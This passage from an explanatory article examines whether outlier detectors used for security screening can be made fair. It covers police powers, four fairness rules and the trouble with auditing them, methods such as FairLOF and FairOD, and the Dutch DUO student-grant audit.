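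None of this helps a man in a thick jacket who is neither disabled nor in a religious minority, so he has to rely on the limits of police powers. Officers in England and Wales can question anyone, but they need reasonable suspicion to detain a person for a search. Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argued in 2025, according to Computer Weekly, that a facial recognition alert does not amount to reasonable suspicion, because the match may be wrong. Their argument seems to apply even more strongly to an outlier score, which doesn't link the person to any offence. A person who knows this can decline to answer, but the officer may find that evasive.

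In December 2025 the Home Office opened a ten-week consultation on a legal framework for police facial recognition. It said it would consider extending the framework to other biometric and "inferential" technologies, which could include software that infers emotions or intentions from behaviour. If the rules apply only when software identifies a person or names an emotion, they would not cover a camera that flags an unknown person as unusual.

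## Can an outlier detector be made fair?

The law mostly applies after a detector has flagged someone. Since 2020, computer scientists have also tried to make detectors fairer by changing their scores or training so that they treat groups more evenly. This requires a rule for what counts as fair.

### Four possible rules

Four rules recur in this research. In the table, A and B are two groups, Pr is a probability, s(x) is the outlier score of person x, and d(x, y) measures how different two people are.

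| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flag rates | Pr(flag given A) = Pr(flag given B) | Members of both groups run the same risk of a flag |
| Equal detection | Pr(flag given a threat in A) = Pr(flag given a threat in B) | Attackers in both groups run the same risk of a flag |
| Equal precision | Pr(threat given a flag in A) = Pr(threat given a flag in B) | A flag is equally strong evidence in both groups |
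| Similar treatment | s(x) − s(y) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people | People who differ little get similar scores |

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that equal flag rates mean each group's share of the flags matches its share of the population.

The similar-treatment rule does not depend on group averages, so it might seem to suit people who are unusual in ways that don't match any recognized group. Trivedi and Tan (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, describe the simplest violation, in which a system treats two people very differently although they differ only in race or gender. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) reports that four models that predict reoffending all failed a test of the rule, which matched each prisoner from one racial group with the most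 similar prisoner from another.

An outlier detector can pass a test that requires similar people to be treated alike and still flag everyone with a limp, because it treats all people who limp the same way. It would fail only if the test's measure of similarity ignored limps, and somebody would first have to decide that a limp has nothing to do with danger.

### Why an auditor can check only one of them

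An auditor checking for equal detection has to know who the real threats were, including those the detector missed. If 1 in 100,000 travellers is an attacker, 50 million travellers would have to pass before the auditor could expect ten attackers from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Any attackers the detector missed would be absent from the records. Checking for equal precision requires only the outcomes of searches, but at this base rate nearly every search finds nothing. The similar-treatment rule requires a distance measure that reflects danger, and nobody can calibrate one without examples of dangerous people.

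Equal flag rates are much easier to check. The auditor needs to know how many people are in each group and how many of them were flagged, but doesn't need any information about threats.

Requiring equal flag rates across groups also makes their false alarm rates nearly equal when threats are rare, and this is most of what matters to harmless people. A group's flag rate is c × b + a × (1 − b), where b is the group's base rate of threats, c is the share of its threats that the detector catches, and a is its false alarm rate. When b is 1 in 100,000, the flag rate and the false alarm rate differ by less than 0.001 percentage points.

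Equal flag rates and equal error rates conflict when threats are more common in one group than another. For example, a detector might catch 80% of smugglers and wrongly flag 1% of other drivers in each of two groups. If smugglers make up 1% of the first group and 2% of the second, it will flag 1.8% of the first and 2.6% of the second. Equalising these rates would mean missing more smugglers in the second group or flagging more innocent drivers in the first. The conflict disappears only if both groups have the same share of smugglers or the detector can't tell smugglers from other drivers.

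Researchers disagree about what to do in such cases. Ding and colleagues think unequal flag rates can be appropriate when there is evidence that base rates differ. P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, would share the inconvenience of being flagged in proportion to group size, whatever the base rates. Evidence about base rates can mislead, because a group that police watch more closely will have more recorded offences.

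An auditor also has to decide how close to equal is close enough. One common standard, borrowed from American employment practice, requires the lower flag rate to be at least 80% of the higher. Another multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that this gives less weight to unfairness towards small groups. In the imaginary crowd, where the detector flagged 59% of the smaller group and 0.7% of the majority, this weighting would shrink a gap of more than 50 percentage points to about one.

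### The imaginary crowd under equal flag rates

That crowd had 100,000 harmless people, 2% of them in a group that moved more than the rest. The detector raised 1,847 flags. If it flagged both groups at the same rate, the smaller group would get 2% of those flags.

| | Flags from one shared threshold | Flags under equal flag rates |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller group (2,000 people) | 1,181 | about 37 |
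| Majority (98,000 people) | 666 | about 1,810 |
| Total | 1,847 | 1,847 |

The risk of being flagged falls from 59% to 1.8% for members of the smaller group and rises from 0.7% to 1.8% for the majority. All 1,847 flags are still false alarms, so the rule has redistributed them without reducing their number.

To get this result, the operator in effect needs two thresholds. A member of the majority would be flagged for a movement score above about 2.4 or below −2.3, while a member of the smaller group could score up to about 5.1 without being flagged. An attacker who passed as a member of the smaller group could therefore behave much more oddly before being detected.

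Drawing 1,847 people at random would also pick about 37 from the smaller group and 1,810 from the majority. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that random flagging satisfies the rule perfectly. They call this failure "laziness", and it can affect only one group. For example, a detector might choose carefully among the majority but pick the required 37 from the smaller group arbitrarily.

### Building the rule into the detector

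The most direct method is to rank each group separately and flag the same share of each. P and Abraham compare it with India's job selection quotas and consider it effective for a single characteristic with a few values. But nationality and ethnicity together could produce more than 2,000 combinations, while staff may have time to check only a few hundred people, so nobody from most of the rare combinations could be selected. Shekhar and colleagues object that the method uses a person's group at the moment of decision, which is unlawful in many settings, such as hiring.

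P and Abraham instead changed the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a person's surroundings are with those of their neighbours. Members of a small group often have neighbours from other groups, who tend to be further away, so their surroundings look emptier. Their method, FairLOF, multiplies the distance to a person's furthest counted neighbour by

1 − λ × W × D × V.

V is the share of the person's neighbours who belong to other groups, and D is the share of the dataset that belongs to the person's group. W grows with the gap between the largest group's share of the data and its share of the ordinary detector's flags. The operator sets the strength of the correction by choosing λ between 0 and 1. If the ordinary detector flags the largest group too often rather than too rarely, the correction lengthens the distance.

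If a dataset is 25% female and a woman in it has men as four of her five neighbours, the correction shortens her distance by 11% when W is 1.1 and λ is 0.5, so she looks less isolated. P and Abraham included D, the group's share of the data, to avoid overcorrecting for very small groups, whose members have hardly any neighbours like themselves. As a result, FairLOF does least for the rarest people. For a group that makes up 2% of the data, the correction cannot exceed about 4%, even at full strength.

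FairLOF was tested on census records, credit card customers, a survey about the use of Wikipedia in universities, and pupils' maths records. None of these datasets marks real outliers, so quality was measured by how closely FairLOF agreed with the ordinary detector. When the two methods agreed on 80% to 90% of the people whom either one flagged, the mismatch between the make-up of the flagged group and that of the dataset shrank by about 30% on average, which is a real improvement but leaves most of the mismatch in place.

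FairOD, the method that Shekhar and colleagues developed, changes an autoencoder's training instead. It minimises three quantities at once:

α × rebuilding error + (1 − α) × correlation between score and group + γ × loss of ranking within groups.

The designers choose α and γ to set the balance. The correlation term uses the absolute value of the correlation, so it penalises the network when members of either group tend to score higher. The ranking term discourages the network from equalising flag rates without ordering people well within each group. It compares the new scores with those of an ordinary autoencoder and penalises changes in order within each group, especially near the top, where the flags fall. When the researchers removed this term, the flag rates usually stayed close to equal, but the order within the groups got worse.

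FairOD uses group membership only in training, so it doesn't need to know whether a new person is, for example, disabled. In tests on six datasets, it flagged the groups at close to equal rates, and on average it scored about nine times better on this measure than the ordinary autoencoder. It found labelled outliers about as well as the autoencoder, sometimes better. That is plausible, because a detector that flags fewer harmless members of a small group can use more of its flags on real outliers.

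However, Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that groups with the same average score can be flagged at different rates, because a group with an ordinary average can contain many extreme scorers.

In *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, Zhang and Davidson (2020) trained two neural networks against each other. The first learns to place normal people close to a fixed centre, and a person's outlier score is the squared distance from that centre. The second learns to predict each person's group from where the first has placed them. The first is then retrained to keep normal people near the centre while making the second's predictions worse, and training alternates between the two until neither improves. If the second network can no longer tell the groups apart, the scores should carry little information about group membership.

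In records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, the ordinary version flagged 198 people from one racial group and 336 from the other. The fair version flagged 263 and 271, and 78% of the people it flagged had also been flagged by the ordinary version. The fair version met the 80% standard on all four datasets, usually with a slight loss of accuracy.

Zhang and Davidson also tried training ordinary detectors on equal numbers of people from each group. These detectors met the 80% standard on only one dataset, and on another they became less fair. This is evidence against the common suggestion that collecting more examples of an under-represented group would solve the problem.

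### Newer methods, and what the tests left out

Later researchers have mostly refined these ideas. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) addresses the autoencoder's tendency to reconstruct data from small groups poorly. It rebalances the groups during training and evens out how the network represents them.

In *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) work with networks that link people with similar records. Their method, DECAF-GAD, splits each person's description into two parts. One part should contain nothing about the person's group, and a second neural network checks this by trying to predict the group from it. For the other part, the method flips the group label, for example from male to female, keeps everything else the same, and penalises any change in the rebuilt data.

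They added this method to three existing detectors and tested them on credit and bail records in which they had planted artificial outliers. The gaps between groups narrowed in most cases, but sometimes the detector became much worse at finding outliers. With one detector on credit card data, the gap in detection rates fell from 29 to 15 percentage points, while the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.69. With another detector, on German credit data, the gap widened from 11 to 16 points. On the German and bail data, every version had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so equalising the flags between groups would do little to justify searches based on them.

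Flipping a label also makes more sense for some characteristics than for others. Someone can change "male" to "female" in one column of a database. But if they change "has Parkinson's" to "does not" and leave the person's tremor in the data, the detector will still react to the tremor.

Removing all information about a group from a model can hamper efforts to reduce bias and even create new bias. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found this both mathematically and in experiments on five tabular datasets and two of chest X-rays, in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* When group membership is related to the outcome, the model needs some of that information. The models they tested learned from labelled outcomes, so the result may not carry over fully to outlier detectors, but contests like Zhang and Davidson's are also meant to hide the group.

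The data in these experiments are very different from what a checkpoint would collect. Four of FairOD's six datasets covered incomes, credit, tweets and online advertisements, and the other two were artificial. The "outliers" included people with high incomes, customers who paid late and abusive tweets. Zhang and Davidson treated celebrities labelled "attractive" as normal and plain faces as anomalies, and they also used handwritten digits. None of these datasets records how people walk, stand or gesture, and none has disability as the protected characteristic.

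Brain scans are a closer comparison, since they at least measure people's bodies. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) compares detectors that learn what a healthy brain looks like and flag whatever differs from it. All of them raised more false alarms in older people's healthy tissue, but the most accurate detectors were among the least biased, even without training for fairness. This suggests that a better detector can sometimes help more than a fairness rule. Brain detectors have an advantage over security systems, though, because doctors can confirm which scans contain a lesion, and a lesion can be detected much more directly than a dangerous intention.

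### Why flagged cases can mislead

A detector can beat random selection in two ways. It can flag people at a higher rate in the group with more threats, or it can pick out the threats within a group. Shekhar and colleagues proved that equal flag rates rule out the first.

The proof compares two averages. If the detector flags every group at the same rate, its overall precision is the average of the groups' precisions, weighted by each group's share of the population. The overall base rate is the average of the groups' base rates, with the same weights. A useful detector has a precision above the base rate, so in at least one group, threats must be more common among flagged members than in the group as a whole. If the detector also preserves the ratio between the groups' base rates, it overstates the base rate of every group.

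An organisation can reasonably use a detector that finds threats more often than chance, but it may then wrongly treat the flagged cases as a representative sample, for example to train its next system. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 people in each of two groups is an attacker, and that the detector flags 1% of each group. If it catches 80% of the attackers in one group but only 20% in the other, 1 in 1,250 flagged people will be an attacker in the first group and 1 in 5,000 in the second. A system trained on these records would rate the first group as four times as dangerous, although attackers are equally common in both.

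Shekhar and colleagues wanted base rates among flagged people to be accurate, but they left this out of FairOD's aims, partly because of this proof. An organisation that wants to compare groups would have to search some people at random as well as those the detector flags.

### When the group is a mixture

Ding and colleagues tested FairOD in simulations that damaged the data for one of two equal groups. When they removed members of that group at random, FairOD kept flag rates, detection, false alarms and precision almost equal across the two groups and lost hardly any accuracy. The isolation forest and the ordinary autoencoder had both flagged the shrunken group too often, so fairness training clearly worked here.

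FairOD did less well when the group was split into many small subgroups. It still balanced flag rates and detection better than the other detectors, but it gave the fragmented group more false alarms and lower precision. It also treated a group unfairly when the group's measurements varied more widely and the real threats were scattered instead of clustered. When the researchers removed only a group's real threats, FairOD's flags became less precise for that group, as the other detectors' did.

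Disabled people are more like the fragmented group than the shrunken one, because they have many different conditions, each shared by few. They resemble it only in structure, since the simulated fragments came from people who took on some traits of the other group. Real threats were far more common in the simulations than at a checkpoint. With almost no attackers, equal flag rates would keep the overall false alarm rates nearly equal, whatever the mixture.

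The unfairness could then move inside the group. FairOD is designed to preserve the order of scores within each group, so the smaller group's 37 flags in the imaginary crowd would go to its highest scorers. Suppose that 100 of its 2,000 members have a severe movement disorder that gives them the highest scores. All 37 flags would fall on those 100 people, so 37% of them would be flagged and none of the other 1,900 would. An auditor would still find that the group's flag rate matched the majority's exactly. *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (2025) notes that rules about groups guarantee only an average for their members.

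Finer categories would help up to a point. Ding and colleagues suggest giving each subgroup its own label, or using detectors that look for clusters. But finer categories contain fewer people, and small groups can make training unstable, so Shekhar and colleagues chose not to train FairOD on combinations such as race and gender. FairOD can therefore equalise flag rates by race and by gender separately, yet still flag women of one race far too often.

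### Knowing who belongs to the group

Both FairOD and Zhang and Davidson's method require a group label for every person in the training data. A camera operator could perhaps label wheelchair users from the footage, but not people with epilepsy, autism or chronic pain. If the operator asked people whether they had a disability, those who chose not to disclose one would count as non-disabled in training, and the correction would leave them out.

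European data protection law restricts the collection of data on health, ethnicity and religion. The AI Act may allow an exception where such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it is still uncertain how the two laws interact (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking disabled volunteers to walk past a camera or through a scanner. They could then publish the flag rates without the operator recording its passengers' health.

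Ding and colleagues also discuss giving each group its own threshold or its own detector. Both remedies require the operator to know a person's group when deciding whether to flag them. The researchers suggest that where groups really differ, such unequal treatment may be the only way to avoid unequal results. Treating people differently by race is legally risky in many settings. Disability law is more flexible in some countries. Britain's Equality Act, for instance, allows organisations to treat disabled people more favourably than others, but a traveller would still have to disclose a disability to benefit.

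### Auditing without group data

Auditors can look for unfairness even without records of who belongs to which group. Holstege and colleagues did this for DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. From 2012 to 2023, DUO scored students for the risk that they were falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The score came from simple rules about type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Although DUO used a checklist, the same auditing method could apply to an outlier detector.

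The auditors' software groups similar students and keeps splitting groups in which the flag rate varies, until a further split would make a group too small. The researchers ran it on four fifths of the data and used the remaining fifth to test whether the differences were more than chance. They also adjusted for the number of comparisons, since a search through many groups turns up some that look unusual by chance.

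The software found three clusters among 214,599 students in 2014. DUO's rules had classed 50% of the students in the first cluster as high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. Students in the first cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The auditors then compared the clusters with national statistics, which gave totals for combinations of the three characteristics but no individual records. They estimated that 41% of the students in the first cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other two.

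An earlier audit had found this disparity using the same national statistics, so the case was a good test of the software. The Dutch government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. DUO's rules did not mention ethnicity, and the problem had gone unnoticed for more than ten years.

Even here, the auditors could check only flag rates, because DUO had investigated and recorded the true situation of just 3,179 students, too few to compare how often the rules were right in each group. Holstege and colleagues also stress that a clustering tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination, because people still have to judge whether a difference has a good justification.

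The tool would do less for people who are each unusual in a different way. The smallest cluster size the auditors considered was 5,000 students, and someone then had to recognise what a cluster's members had in common. Twenty people with the same rare condition would be grouped with many others, and thousands of disabled people with different conditions might never form a cluster. Linking repeat flags on the same person would avoid this problem without requiring health information, but it would mean keeping records of harmless people for longer.

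### Is oddity the right thing to measure?

P and Abraham base the moral case for equal flag rates on luck egalitarianism, arguing that people do not choose their sex or ethnicity and so should not bear extra burdens because of it. The same reasoning applies to most disabilities. If an agency is going to search 1,847 people anyway, it seems fairer for everyone to share the inconvenience than for 2% of the crowd to bear most of it. The FairOD results suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small. To train a detector this way, an operator must also ask which groups its system affects, a question that most of the operators described so far never answered.

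However, the argument from luck applies to individuals as well as groups. A person with a severe tremor did not choose to be the most unusual member of their group, but a detector with equal average flag rates across groups can still flag them every time. The argument therefore favours random selection, and a detector has to find more threats than random selection does to justify replacing it.

Shekhar and colleagues first require that a detector's precision exceed the base rate. They rely on experts to choose suitable features, and think it reasonable to expect a detector built on those features to do better than chance. They can test this expectation in their experiments because the datasets record who paid late or posted abuse. In screening for attackers, it remains an assumption. If unusual movement is unrelated to attacking people, a perfectly fair detector only spreads pointless searches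 evenly.

Ding and colleagues call a detector fair if its flags depend only on features that indicate risk, and not on features that merely reflect group membership or are irrelevant to both risk and group. A limp or a turban could not raise anyone's score in a fair detector unless it was a sign of danger. The definition also protects people who belong to no recognised group, such as a man in an unseasonable coat.

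In a simulation, the researchers know which features indicate risk because they created them. Security agencies usually don't know this, so they can apply the definition only in part, by leaving out features that many harmless people cannot change and that nobody has shown to indicate danger, such as gait, posture and eye contact. The detector would then no longer flag an attacker for walking strangely, but this is a small loss when there is no evidence that attackers do.

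Fairness training is easier to justify where officials can verify their results, as with smuggling, benefit fraud or late payment. They can check some people at random, confirm that the detector does better than random selection, and then use a method like FairOD to stop a small group from bearing more than its share of the mistakes. Without that comparison, a useless detector could seem acceptable because it flags groups at equal rates.
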